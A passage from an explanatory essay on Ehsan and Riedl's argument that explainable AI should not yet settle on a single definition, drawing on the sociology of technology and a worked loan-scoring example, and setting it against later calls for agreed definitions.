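# Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl on whether explainable AI needs a single definition

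## How explainable AI came to have many definitions

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the workings or decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Researchers have never agreed on what makes a system explainable. Some require that a person be able to follow its calculation from input to output. Others require that it give people a reason they can use, whether or not that reason describes the calculation. In 2022 Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that the field should not settle on one definition yet. Complaints about the field's vocabulary went back to at least 2016.

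The wish for explanations is much older than that. Clinciu and Hastie (2019), in *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology*, trace the term "explainable" to the mid-1970s, the period of expert systems, programs that applied rules people had written. Anyone who doubted such a program could, in principle, read its rules. A deep neural network has no such rules to read, because it learns from examples by adjusting its parameters. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe networks with hundreds of layers and millions of parameters as black boxes. Their count of publications shows that interest in explaining such models spread through the research community only from 2017.

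People want explanations for different reasons. In *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)*, Gerlings, Shollo and Constantiou (2020) searched for articles from 2016 to 2020 and found 221. After screening these and adding others traced through citations, they reviewed 64 papers and sorted the motives for wanting explanations. Some researchers wanted users to trust the system. Others wanted to comply with the European Union's data protection law (the GDPR), catch bias, defend a decision after the fact, or check that the model worked. One kind of explanation probably wouldn't serve all these purposes.

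### One refused loan, several explanations

A small invented case shows how far the kinds differ. Suppose that a lender scores each application like this:

score = 2 × income (in tens of thousands) − 3 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 4. An applicant with an income of 40,000 and two missed payments scores 8 − 6 = 2, so the lender refuses the loan. The example is useful because the rule is fully visible, so readers can check every explanation against it.

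A *feature attribution* gives each input a score for its share in the output, relative to a baseline. Suppose the baseline is an applicant with an income of 50,000 and no missed payments, who scores 10. The refused applicant scores 2, and their lower income accounts for −2 of the difference and their missed payments for −6. One test of an attribution is whether its parts add up to the whole difference, as these do. The result depends heavily on the baseline, and two attributions with different baselines can both be correct. Compared with someone who earns 30,000, has no missed payments and scores 6, the same applicant's income gets +2 and counts in their favour.

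For images, the usual attribution is a *saliency map*, which highlights the regions that counted towards the output. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes the common method, which is to compute how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and highlight the pixels with the largest effect. Applied to the loan, this method gives 2 for income and −3 for missed payments for every applicant, because it measures sensitivity and ignores the applicant's actual income and missed payments. In a deep network the sensitivities vary from image to image, and Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

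A *counterfactual explanation* states a small change to the input that would have changed the output. With one fewer missed payment, the applicant would score 5, and with an income of 50,000, exactly 4. Either change would get the loan approved. To test a counterfactual, one runs the altered application through the model and checks whether the lender approves it. But one might also want to know whether the applicant can make the change. The applicant can't go back and pay last year's bill on time, so the first counterfactual is true but doesn't help the applicant much.

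A *free-text explanation* justifies a decision in ordinary language. The lender might write that it refused the application because of the missed payments. That is true as far as it goes, since the missed payments have the largest attribution, but it doesn't tell the applicant that earning 10,000 more would have been enough. Applicants who are asked whether the letter is clear may well say yes. But the omission of income counts against the letter in a test of *faithfulness*, which is how far an explanation matches what the model actually did, and a clerk who had never seen the rule could have written the same sentence. Lipton discusses a real system of this kind, in which a second model learns to imitate the explanations of human players. Its output may sound plausible and still misdescribe the decisions.

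So two research teams could both report progress on explainability, one because its attributions sum correctly and the other because applicants liked the letter, and we would learn nothing about one result from the other.

### The dispute over words

Lipton's essay for a 2016 workshop was an early, blunt criticism of researchers who kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". After reviewing the literature, Lipton concluded the latter and called the concept "simultaneously important and slippery".

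Lipton then usefully divided the word's meanings into two groups. The first concerns transparency, or how the model works. A model is *simulatable* if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, such as whether someone can prove that it will reach a unique solution. The second group covers what Lipton called post-hoc explanations, such as saliency maps and verbal justifications, which can be informative without showing how the model works.

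Separating the meanings of "interpretable" cast doubt on the common belief that linear models, like the lender's rule, are interpretable and deep networks are not. Lipton agreed with that belief for algorithmic transparency. But a linear model with a huge number of inputs is not simulatable, and its weights can mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

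Lipton's remedy was that any claim about interpretability "should fix a specific definition". This requires only that each paper say which meaning it is using. The field need not agree on one, and could follow the rule while using six. The later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, is a bit stricter and says that the several ideas must be disentangled before any progress can be made. It also gives the example of a refused loan, where the applicant may want reasons in order to strengthen the next application or to contest a flawed premise. In the invented case above, those two wishes call for different explanations.

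Others wanted to drop some of the vocabulary, or the demand behind it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguished interpretable models from black boxes explained after the fact. Rudin called the word "explanation" misleading and advised using interpretable models instead. The philosopher Maya Krishnan went further in *Against Interpretability* (2020), arguing that "interpretability" and related terms have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, and so are poor tools for solving the problems that led people to ask for interpretability. Krishnan also disputes that the black box problem is as real or as important as most people assume. If someone suspects the lender of discrimination, for example, comparing refusals across groups of similar applicants might settle the matter sooner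 than explaining any single refusal. But an applicant who wants to know what to do next does seem to need some kind of explanation.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues took the opposite course and tried to write the missing definition. They began with the one used by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, for its XAI programme, which refers to techniques that let people understand, appropriately trust and manage AI systems. They found it incomplete because it omits other purposes, such as fairness and the search for causes. They then turned to a dictionary, which defined an explanation as the details or reasons someone gives to make a thing clear or easy to understand, and replaced the person with a model. Because both the choice of details and the clarity of the result depend on the audience, they added the audience to the definition. In their final version, an AI system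 is explainable, for a given audience, if it produces details or reasons that make its functioning "clear or easy to understand".

The definition is a single sentence, but it leaves the audience open, so a system can satisfy it for the lender's engineers and fail it for the applicant. Many later disagreements could in principle be treated as differences in audience, but not all of them. The definition requires an explanation to be about the system's functioning, which some free-text explanations are not, and it doesn't require the explanation to be accurate. Accuracy does appear a page earlier, in the glossary of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, where an explanation is supposed to be an accurate stand-in for the decision maker. They also concede that it is hard to measure objectively whether somebody has understood something, so the definition sets a goal without giving a way to tell whether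 a system has met it.

Meanwhile, Clinciu and Hastie tried to standardize the field's terms, partly because the law was starting to require explanations and engineering standards on transparency were on the way. They took four terms that researchers were using interchangeably (transparency, intelligibility, interpretability and explainability), collected dictionary entries and quotations for each, and drew a diagram of how the terms overlap. In their scheme, a model can be interpretable without needing an explanation. However, their diagram leaves out post-hoc interpretation, which made up much of what the field was producing.

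Two years later the list had grown. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, counted seventeen common terms, "include, but are not limited to", and found authors defining one by means of another, as in "something is explainable when we can interpret it". They sorted the words into properties of a system (transparency, interpretability), roles that information can play (evidence, justification) and actions people perform with it (to interpret, to make sense of). Explainability they defined as insights that lead to understanding, and they put the idea into a formula:

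Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background Knowledge)

The vertical bar means "given". A person reasons about what the system makes visible, given what they already know, and should come to understand it. Sokol and Flach's example is a decision tree, a model that asks a series of yes-or-no questions. A reader who knows how to follow a small tree can understand it. If the tree grows large enough, most readers can no longer reason about it even though every branch is still visible, so it is transparent but no longer explainable. Sokol and Flach at least propose a test, which is to question the person afterwards, as a teacher would. They also cite an experiment in which people without technical training misread a drawing of a decision tree because they assumed the question at the top was the most important one.

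This improves on a glossary. It also makes explainability depend so much on the person that no system can have a single explainability score.

### Ehsan and Riedl ask "explainable to whom?"

Ehsan and Riedl approached the dispute from the user's perspective. They named their approach in *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), and the name is often shortened to HCXAI. They first consider who needs the explanation and in what social setting, and only then what the system should provide. In their standard example, a self-driving car's engineer and its passenger need different things from an explanation.

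Ehsan and Riedl's own technical work shows what they were willing to count as an explanation. In *rationale generation*, a system produces a sentence explaining an action as if a human had performed it and were thinking aloud. They trained a program to play *Frogger*, a video game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river, and collected more than 2,000 pairs of actions and rationales by asking 60 people to explain the moves. A neural network of the kind used for translation then learned to turn game situations into rationales. One version received only the small window around the frog that the playing program used. Another received the whole screen, including things the playing program ignored, to produce fuller rationales. Participants preferred the detailed rationales when the context permitted. Ehsan and Riedl acknowledge that the method gives up an accurate view of the decision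 process in return for speed, and they say that an explanation need not show how a model works. This is a serious defect if explanations are judged by faithfulness, but they consider it acceptable if a non-expert can follow the explanation while the game is running.

Ehsan later extended the idea of explainability beyond the model. In *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, published in The Gradient, Ehsan describes a company whose AI system helped security analysts find firewall ports left open by mistake. The system was accurate and explained itself, but the analysts ignored it. They told Ehsan in interviews that they, not the machine, would be blamed for any mistake. They wanted to see what colleagues had done with similar recommendations, and once the company showed them, use of the system rose sharply. Ehsan gives no figures, and this is a single case reported by the consultant who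 solved it. But if a record of colleagues' decisions counts as part of explainability, then definitions that cover only the model's functioning are too narrow. A sceptic could answer that the record is useful but belongs under another name, perhaps accountability, and that calling it explainability is how a field ends up with seventeen terms.

The best evidence from this line of work is an experiment that Ehsan, Passi and colleagues reported in *The Who in Explainable AI* (2021). They recruited 96 students from a university AI course and 53 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers reported no knowledge of AI or programming, and they averaged 0.91 on a five-point knowledge test, compared with 4.73 for the students. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and relying on robots to fetch supplies across a field of boulders and a river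 of lava. The three robots performed identical actions and differed only in their messages. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another only announced its moves ("I will stand still"), and the third displayed unlabelled numbers. These numbers were Q-values, the program's estimates of how much future reward each possible action would bring. Participants watched each robot succeed and fail, ranked the three on five qualities, and explained their rankings in writing.

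Both groups liked the robot that gave reasons. Across all participants, its odds of a higher rank were 5.5 times those of the announcing robot, whose odds were 2.66 times those of the robot with the numbers. The groups differed on the other two robots. The workers' odds of ranking the announcing robot higher were about twice the students', while the students' odds of ranking the robot with the numbers higher were about twice the workers'. The oddest result is that the students judged the robot with the numbers more intelligent than the announcing robot (p = 0.011), even though they found the announcing robot easier to understand (p = 0.002).

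The written answers suggest why. Students took the numbers as a sign of an algorithm at work and thought they could use them to debug the robot, although Q-values do not show why the program prefers one action to another. Some workers were impressed for the opposite reason. One wrote of NR, the robot with the numbers, "Because I could not understand [NR's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent". Ehsan and colleagues' first main finding is that both groups had an unwarranted faith in numbers, for different reasons. The second is that each group found a value in the messages that the designers had not intended. The students hoped to diagnose faults, while the workers took the plain announcements as reassurance that the robot was doing what it said. The third is that both groups wanted a robot to communicate like a human but differed on what counts as humanlike. Ordinary language was not enough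 for the students, who thought the announcing robot too simple. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), the revised version presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, gives the first two findings in its abstract.

The study measured perceptions. Participants did not have to predict what a robot would do or repair one, so the study cannot show what each of them understood. A university class and an online workforce also differ in more than their knowledge of AI, and Ehsan and colleagues say that they deliberately chose a stark contrast as a first step. Still, the study is good evidence that the same explanation does different things for different people. It is weaker evidence that explainability needs several definitions, since the audience-relative definition of 2019 already allows for such differences. Letting the audience decide what counts as an explanation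 is also risky, because the workers valued announcements that contained no reasons, and Ehsan and colleagues point out that somebody could meet a legal demand for explanations with such messages.

They concluded that nobody can foresee every way people will use an explanation, and that designers who ignore the "interpretive flexibility" of different groups would severely limit what XAI systems can do. The phrase comes from the sociology of technology, and they cited Wiebe Bijker's book *Of Bicycles, Bakelites, and Bulbs* for it. They mentioned the idea only in passing in 2021, in a discussion of design, but a year later Ehsan and Riedl based their argument against a single definition on it.

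## The argument of 2022 and its revision in 2024

The argument rests on the Social Construction of Technology (SCOT), the theory that social groups, not technical merit alone, determine what a technology is and what form it takes. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Pinch and Bijker based SCOT's method partly on studies of science, which had begun to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of social cause. Their main technological example was the bicycle.

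### How the air tyre won

In SCOT, a *relevant social group* is a set of people who share a meaning for a technology, whether or not they use it. Pinch and Bijker include the "anti-cyclists" who threw stones at riders and thrust sticks into their wheels, since the bicycle clearly meant something to them. They also treat women as a separate group of cyclists, because custom kept women off the high-wheeled penny-farthing.

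*Interpretive flexibility* means that one technology can mean different things to different groups. Athletic young men saw the penny-farthing as a sports machine. Its pedals drove the front wheel directly, so a larger wheel meant more speed at the same rate of pedalling. One turn carried the rider about 4.5 metres on a 56-inch wheel and about 3.2 metres on a 40-inch wheel, and some builders kept enlarging the wheel. Women and older men saw a machine that could throw its rider over the handlebars. Builders who cared about that problem lowered the front wheel and moved the saddle back. The groups' different views of the penny-farthing thus led builders to make different machines.

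*Closure* is the point at which dispute ends and people take one meaning or design for granted. Pinch and Bijker describe the invention of the "safety bicycle" as a process lasting from 1879 to 1898. By the end, anyone who said "safety bicycle" meant one with low wheels, a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres, without having to list these features.

Dunlop, the inventor of the air tyre, offered it as a cure for vibration. At first, most engineers thought it a monstrosity and the public laughed at it. One reviewer of a cycle show feared that it would slip on muddy roads and thought its looks alone would keep it out of general use. Racing cyclists on high wheels did not regard vibration as a problem. Then someone fitted air tyres to a racing bicycle. Spectators jeered until it outpaced every rival, and soon no serious racer would compete on anything else. The racers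 and the public had accepted the tyre as the answer to another problem, how to go as fast as possible, though Dunlop had not persuaded them about vibration. Pinch and Bijker call this closure by redefinition of the problem.

They also describe *rhetorical closure*, in which someone simply declares the problem solved. An advertisement for the Facile, a bicycle with a 40- or 42-inch front wheel, promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were dangerous. Closure requires only that the groups see the problem as solved. Both mechanisms could occur in XAI. A company could announce that its system is explainable, or a method that misdescribes the model could win acceptance because users find it helpful.

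### The argument in two pages

Ehsan and Riedl applied these ideas to their own field in *Social Construction of XAI* (2022), a two-page paper they presented as a poster at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

Ehsan and Riedl treat two research communities as their relevant social groups. Researchers in natural language processing often build question-answering systems in which the explanation is additional text justifying the correct answer, while those in computer vision use saliency maps. Because the communities build different things, they may also evaluate them differently. Ehsan and Riedl consider this a major reason for the field's many definitions.

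The example is stronger than they make it. A saliency map concerns the model's prediction, whereas a justification of the correct answer concerns the answer. If the model answers wrongly, a text can explain the right answer very well and have nothing to do with what the model did. So the two communities differ over what counts as a working explanation. Pinch and Bijker quote the sociologist Mulkay, who says it is easy to show that television means different things in different settings, but much harder to show that people differ over what counts as a working television set. In XAI, people do seem to differ in this second way.

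Ehsan and Riedl point out that bicycles have had more than 200 years to reach what they call "clusters of closures", while XAI has had far less time. Interest in XAI had spread through the research community only about five years before they wrote. The 200-year comparison is a poor one, since the safety bicycle took only nineteen years to settle, but their argument holds even against that shorter period.

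They conclude that the field should not force agreement on a single definition. Early XAI mostly served developers and data scientists. Researchers later turned to people without AI expertise and to the social setting of a system, as in Ehsan and Riedl's own human-centered XAI. Ehsan and Riedl argue that much of this later work would have lacked the "intellectual space to flourish" if the field had settled on a meaning too early. Meanwhile, the field is held together by the shared goal of making an AI system's functioning or decisions easy for people to understand.

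Ehsan and Riedl draw four conclusions. XAI is pluralistic, and nobody can expect conformity at this stage. Researchers must say precisely what they mean by explainability and justify how their conception serves some of the field's shared goals. They should use SCOT to study who is saying what in the field, when and why. Because the notion of XAI is still changing, they can influence it and should do so responsibly.

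Ehsan and Riedl use the demand for precision to separate their view from definitional relativism, the view that any definition is as good as any other. They write that pluralism does not mean that "anything goes". They end by arguing that XAI can make progress without agreeing on the meaning of explainability, just as AI research has made progress without agreeing on the meaning of "intelligence".

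A slip in Ehsan and Riedl's use of SCOT makes their conclusion less clear. They illustrate interpretive flexibility with mountain bikes, electric bikes and BMX bikes, which are different products sold side by side. Pinch and Bijker described rival meanings of a single machine, and the safety bicycle eventually displaced the penny-farthing. The first example implies that XAI will permanently keep several settled definitions, each for its own purpose, while the second implies that it will settle on one. Ehsan and Riedl never choose between these outcomes, since their phrase "clusters of closures" fits the first and "at this stage" fits the second.

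### What changed in 2024

Ehsan and Riedl kept most of the wording when they revised *Social construction of XAI* for the journal *Patterns* (2024), but some of the small changes matter.

In 2024, Ehsan and Riedl rewrote the field's shared goal as making a system's functioning or decisions understandable to people "such that they can take informed actions". In the invented loan case, the lender blames missed payments in a letter that is easy to understand, so the letter arguably meets the 2022 goal. It does poorly on the 2024 goal because it doesn't mention income, which the applicant might be able to change. The new goal is more demanding and probably better, but Ehsan and Riedl present both versions as a general consensus. They cited a paper by Vera Liao and Kush Varshney for the first and their own 2020 paper for the second. Those citations are weak evidence that the field had adopted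 an extra condition in fifteen months.

They also changed what authors must justify. In 2022 they required a conception of explainability to serve goals shared across the field. In 2024 they asked authors to first identify the stakeholders and their needs, then show that the conception serves the shared goals of "the relevant social group". This advice is more concrete, but it weakens the common standard. The lender is a stakeholder too, and if its goal is to receive fewer complaints, a soothing letter may serve that goal well. Ehsan and Riedl would presumably reject the letter by appealing to informed action, but they don't explain which goals take priority when a group's goals conflict with the field's.

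In the revision, Ehsan and Riedl also acknowledge that researchers have no universal consensus on how to evaluate XAI methods. They add that SCOT has the strength of dealing with relativism through closure, since some interpretations eventually become the norm. Their example, the mountain bike, is an awkward choice.

Ehsan and Riedl followed their own advice about precision in *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024), a paper on large language models. They adopt "for our purposes" the broad definition that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. Their "metric for success" is *actionability*, or what a user can do with the information in an explanation, such as change the inputs, contest a decision or learn when to use the system. They ask how a high-school student who uses ChatGPT for homework would benefit from knowing what activates neuron 2142, a single unit in the network. The student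 probably wouldn't, but an engineer who wanted to modify the network might, so actionability still depends on the audience. Even so, proposing one metric of success is a step towards closure, only six months after the *Patterns* piece.

### Would early agreement do harm?

"Neither feasible nor desirable" combines two claims that need different evidence. Describing the field is enough to show that a single definition isn't feasible, since researchers disagree for reasons rooted in their methods and tasks, and nobody can make them agree. Showing that it isn't desirable requires comparing the harm of early agreement with the harm of continued confusion. Ehsan and Riedl offer little on this beyond the remark about intellectual space, and they name no line of work that a definition has stopped. Human-centered XAI still developed after Barredo Arrieta and colleagues published a general definition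 in 2019.

Ehsan and Riedl could answer that publishing a definition doesn't force it on anyone, and that the harm would come if journals, funders or regulators rejected work that didn't fit it. The example of the air tyre supports this reply better than anything in their own text. If engineers had written a standard for bicycle tyres when Dunlop's first appeared, and had required good grip on mud, the air tyre might have failed it, and racers would then never have found out how fast it was.

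But the tyre's history can also be used against Ehsan and Riedl. The tyre won on a racetrack, where everyone could see who finished first. Pinch and Bijker point out that a race is not a neutral test, since the track differs from the road, but racers and spectators at least shared the same test. According to Ehsan and Riedl, XAI has no shared test. If each community keeps its own way of evaluating explanations, it is hard to see how any one explanation could prevail as the tyre did.

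Keeping a question open can also cause problems. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, cite research on American weapons projects whose designs would not settle because so many groups could impose demands that managers kept adding features. Two teams that cannot compare their explanation methods are also worse off, though nobody in this dispute has measured by how much.

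Ehsan and Riedl don't explain in either version of the argument how to tell when "too early" ends, and in *Explainable AI Reloaded* they still describe the field as in "its infancy". SCOT does supply a sign, since closure has arrived when people use a word without spelling out the details. Ehsan and Riedl's advice would hide that sign, because they ask every author to spell out the details. But readers can compare written definitions, and if more and more papers contained the same one, that would show the field was converging. Ehsan and Riedl could easily have proposed this test.

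Closure may also never come. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) use SCOT to study the transparency of generative AI, a broader idea that includes explanation. They suggest that people may never agree on transparency because they use these systems for so many purposes, from medicine to creative work. If the same holds for explainability, Ehsan and Riedl could drop "at this stage" and argue for permanent pluralism, but they could no longer use closure as their answer to relativism.

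### Which meaning wins

That answer has a problem in any case, because a relativist, who thinks that no definition is better than another, can accept that one of them will become the norm. Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, explains that SCOT researchers deliberately avoid judging whether a technology works or which group is right about it. This makes sense for a historian who wants to know why people accepted a tyre, but someone choosing a definition of explainability has to make that judgement. The lender's letter, for example, is unfaithful to the scoring rule even if the lender and the applicant are both satisfied with it. The demands for precision and for a justified conception are stronger answers to relativism than closure is, and both were already in the 2022 text.

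Closure can also go badly for people who had no part in it. Klein and Kleinman take an example from Bijker's later work on fluorescent lighting. Lamp manufacturers and electricity companies settled on a high-intensity lamp, although another proposed design would have let consumers buy less electricity. The manufacturers needed the electricity companies' help to promote their lamps, and nobody informed the public. Klein and Kleinman object that SCOT treats groups as equals and does not explain why one group's meaning prevails. Researchers using SCOT can even miss the losers, because they find the relevant groups by asking known participants to name others, and those participants may never mention a group they have shut out.

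Both of Ehsan and Riedl's worked examples of a relevant group in XAI are communities of researchers, and neither includes the refused loan applicant. Their definition of a relevant group does cover people affected by a technology, their other work (including the robot experiment) pays close attention to non-experts, and they had only a few pages. But the choice of examples makes pluralism look easier than it is. Language and vision researchers can each keep their own definition and carry on working, whereas a lender and an applicant have to deal with the same letter. If both definitions are acceptable, the lender will probably write the letter that suits the lender.

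The survey by Smith and colleagues gives some idea of how meaning and power compare. They questioned 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on policy. Accuracy and privacy were the top two concerns in all three groups. The groups also gave thirteen transparency features, such as source citations and independent audits, almost the same average importance (82, 84 and 83 out of 100). They differed more in whether they said they could get these features. When only yes and no answers are counted, users reported a feature as available 47% of the time on average, compared with 65% for builders and 60% for policymakers.

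These figures suggest that unequal access is a bigger problem than rival meanings. However, the participants chose goals and rated features from lists the researchers wrote, which limits how far their meanings could diverge. Builders were also more likely than users to care about understanding how a system works. This difference is the one most closely related to explainability, and it supports Ehsan and Riedl's argument.

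Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (1993) questions whether closure lasts. In the 1970s, riders in Marin County, California, built mountain bikes from old frames whose shallow angles suited fast descents. Riders in the logging country of the American Northwest wanted steeper frames, which gave more control over small logs. By about 1989 the angles had settled at a compromise. By 1992 several manufacturers were varying the angles by frame size, to fit the rider rather than the terrain, and a designer told Rosen that the angles had nothing to do with performance.

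Rosen concluded that the mountain bike "will never stabilize definitively", partly because manufacturers were competing by constantly releasing new models. Ehsan and Riedl claim only that "certain interpretations" of mountain bikes reached closure, and Rosen agrees that particular features can stay stable for a while. So the example supports partial and temporary closure, which isn't enough to get rid of relativism. Explainable AI researchers may also have a reason to leave the definition of explainability open, because a new explanation method is easier to publish if its inventors can choose the definition it has to meet.

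### A definition under another name

Ehsan and Riedl's shared goal looks very much like a definition. It resembles the one by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, but adds the requirement of informed action and widens the audience to people in general. It also excludes any system whose explanations nobody can understand or whose explanations leave people unable to act. If the field agrees on this goal, it already has a single definition, and the dispute is about how much more that definition should include.

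Ehsan and Riedl's goal describes what explanations are for but not how to tell whether one has succeeded, so two teams can share the goal and still disagree about whether a saliency map achieves it. The 2019 definition had the same gap, and people still called it a definition. The goal is also vague about faithfulness. It requires an understandable account of the system's "functioning or decisions", and the "or" seems to allow a text that makes a decision understandable while misdescribing how the system reached it. The word "informed" might exclude such a text, if a false explanation cannot inform anyone. Ehsan and Riedl don't say whether they intend this, although their own rationale generation depends on the answer.

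The comparison with "intelligence" has a related weakness. AI researchers could do without a definition of intelligence partly because they had common tests. Two teams could compare their error rates on the same set of images without discussing what intelligence is. In XAI, researchers disagree about the tests as well as the definition, so the success of AI research is a poor guide to how XAI will fare.

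## Researchers who want agreed definitions, 2023 to 2026

Ehsan and Riedl thought the field could manage without a common definition for now. Other researchers have since argued that it can't, or that the confusion does more harm than Ehsan and Riedl acknowledged.

Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, included the field's vocabulary in a manifesto of 27 open problems. The nineteen authors, who include philosophers and a legal scholar as well as computer scientists, sort researchers into those who propose explicit definitions and those who consider such attempts "futile, impossible, counterproductive or unnecessary". They side with the first group and cite Krishnan, Lipton, and Ehsan and Riedl's 2022 paper as examples of the second.

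Longo and colleagues' manifesto describes a camp that thinks the search for definitions is "doomed to failure". That description fits Krishnan best. Lipton asked authors to fix a specific definition, which would be an odd request from someone who thought definitions futile. Ehsan and Riedl argued that a single definition would be counterproductive at "this stage" of the field, and that research could go on without one. They included the qualification about timing in the abstract of the paper that the manifesto cites. They also expected some interpretations to reach closure, so they didn't think the search was doomed.

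The two camps' remedies are also closer than they suggest. Longo and colleagues want authors, at a minimum, always to say what they mean by their terms, as Ehsan and Riedl also advise. Longo and colleagues would prefer to define the terms "once and for all", by collecting existing uses, comparing them and judging each against agreed criteria. Two of the nineteen, Del Ser and Herrera, had already helped to write the 2019 definition by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, which had not ended the dispute. Elsewhere in the manifesto, Longo and colleagues recommend shared glossaries that researchers update periodically. Those updates would mean that the definitions were not settled once and for all, so the two camps now mostly disagree about whether to write down the best current version and ask everyone to use it.

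Longo and colleagues also suggest treating explainability as psychologists treat intelligence, by splitting it into parts that researchers can measure separately. (Ehsan and Riedl had used intelligence to show that a field can do without a definition.) In the invented loan case, the lender's letter might score well for clarity and badly for faithfulness, and nobody would have to decide which one is really explainability. This seems the most promising idea in the manifesto. But a lender still wouldn't know which score matters more, and some of the parts are disputed. For example, philosophers disagree about whether a false account can ever give someone understanding, and most definitions of explainability rely on that word.

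### What fifteen practitioners and researchers said

In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked people who work on explaining language-processing systems what they meant by "explainability" and "interpretability". They contacted 94 experts and interviewed 15, ten from industry and five from universities. Seven of the 15 said the terms were interchangeable. Ten took explainability to mean accounting for a model's output, whatever happens inside the model, and ten took interpretability to mean understanding the model's inner workings. At least two people therefore called the terms interchangeable but still gave explainability its separate meaning.

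Dhaini and colleagues conclude that there is no consensus, but two-thirds agreement on each word is arguably not bad, and the people from industry were more consistent than the academics. With so few interviews, this may be chance, but it is what one would expect if a group were slowly reaching closure without anyone imposing a definition.

Most of the interviewees wanted common definitions, though Dhaini and colleagues don't say how many. They had asked directly about the need for "strong definitions", which few people would reject. The definitions would distinguish two terms, but they would not establish whether an explanation is good. Judging explanations was probably the more pressing problem, because 11 of the 15 interviewees said their current methods did not meet their goals, and many had trouble evaluating explanations. Some also asked for explanations tailored to each type of user,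 so they evidently saw no conflict between one definition and many kinds of explanation.

### The true causal model as a standard

Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, argues that XAI has a ground truth, a correct explanation against which to check the others, but that it is hard to find. Many researchers blame the state of XAI on the lack of a ground truth. Karimi proposes the true causal model of the relevant system as the standard, and cites Ehsan and Riedl's 2024 text as a sign that definitions remain in dispute, but does not discuss their argument.

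A *structural causal model* lists the variables in a system, gives an equation for how each one depends on its causes, and assigns probabilities to outside influences. Someone who has the model can calculate what would happen if a person changed one of the variables, which correlations alone do not reveal. Karimi sorts the field's questions into six:

| Question | In the loan case |
|---|---|
| What explains the distribution of the data? | Why do some groups of applicants miss more payments? |
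| What underlying factors generate the data? | What makes people miss payments? |
| How does the model turn inputs into outputs? | What is the scoring rule? |
| How do its internal mechanisms work? | How does the rule weigh income and missed payments? |
| Why did it make this decision for this input? | Why did the lender refuse this applicant? |
| Why would a different input have changed the decision? | Why would one fewer missed payment have brought approval? |

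Karimi then proves two claims. Let M be the true causal model and Q(M) be its answer to a question Q. Karimi defines an answer to Q as accurate and complete if it equals Q(M).

The sufficiency claim is that anyone with full access to M can answer all six questions correctly. This follows almost immediately, because the correct answers are defined as the ones M gives. The proof mainly shows how to calculate them. Answering the last question involves working out which outside influences fit the actual case, changing the input while holding those influences fixed, and recalculating the decision.

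The necessity claim is that any model M′ that differs from M will get at least one of the six questions wrong. Karimi assumes that for any two different models, at least one question has different answers, so Q(M′) ≠ Q(M) for some Q. Since Q(M) is correct by definition, this assumption already implies that M′ gets a question wrong, and the theorem adds very little to it.

Karimi denies that this is a tautology and compares M to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible predictor for a given problem. Researchers almost never have that classifier, but it gives them a target to approximate. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but the Bayes classifier is the best by a measure that people already accepted, the rate of wrong predictions. In XAI, people are still arguing about which measure to use, and Karimi chooses one in the definition.

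The necessity claim is also weaker than it sounds, because it concerns all six questions together. An applicant who asks whether one fewer missed payment would have changed the decision needs to know only the lender's rule, not why people miss payments.

Causal knowledge of the world matters once the applicant acts on the answer. Suppose the applicant takes a better-paid job in another city, which raises their income to 50,000, but misses another payment during the move. Their score is then 10 − 9 = 1, lower than before. The counterfactual described the rule correctly but was poor advice. Karimi makes the same point about advising someone to get more education, because studying also changes their age and future salary.

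But the loan case shows that the true model can rule out false explanations without determining which true one to give. The scoring rule is completely visible, yet one refusal had several correct explanations, including two attributions that disagreed about whether income helped or hurt. Karimi more or less grants this, saying that the level of causal detail should depend on the stakeholder's objective and that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to spot patterns. Karimi also calls an exhaustive model of the world "neither feasible nor desirable" for most tasks, the same phrase Ehsan and Riedl had used about a single definition.

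### Many methods, few stated objectives

The most substantial case for agreement comes from Moshkovitz, Srinivas and eight colleagues (2026), including Cynthia Rudin, who had earlier advised people to stop explaining black boxes. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, they argue that the field develops methods before deciding what they are for, so its results do not build on one another. They want foundations to take priority over new methods, though they don't ask anyone to stop work on methods. They support their case with two surveys.

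For the first, they searched abstracts from three large machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) for words such as "explainable" and "interpretable". Most of the papers dated from 2023 and 2024. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the 617 papers that claimed to be mainly about explainability and to answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each. According to its answers, 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution and only 11% gave a formal definition of what explainability or interpretability entails; 56% claimed to test faithfulness, while 11% reported a study with users.

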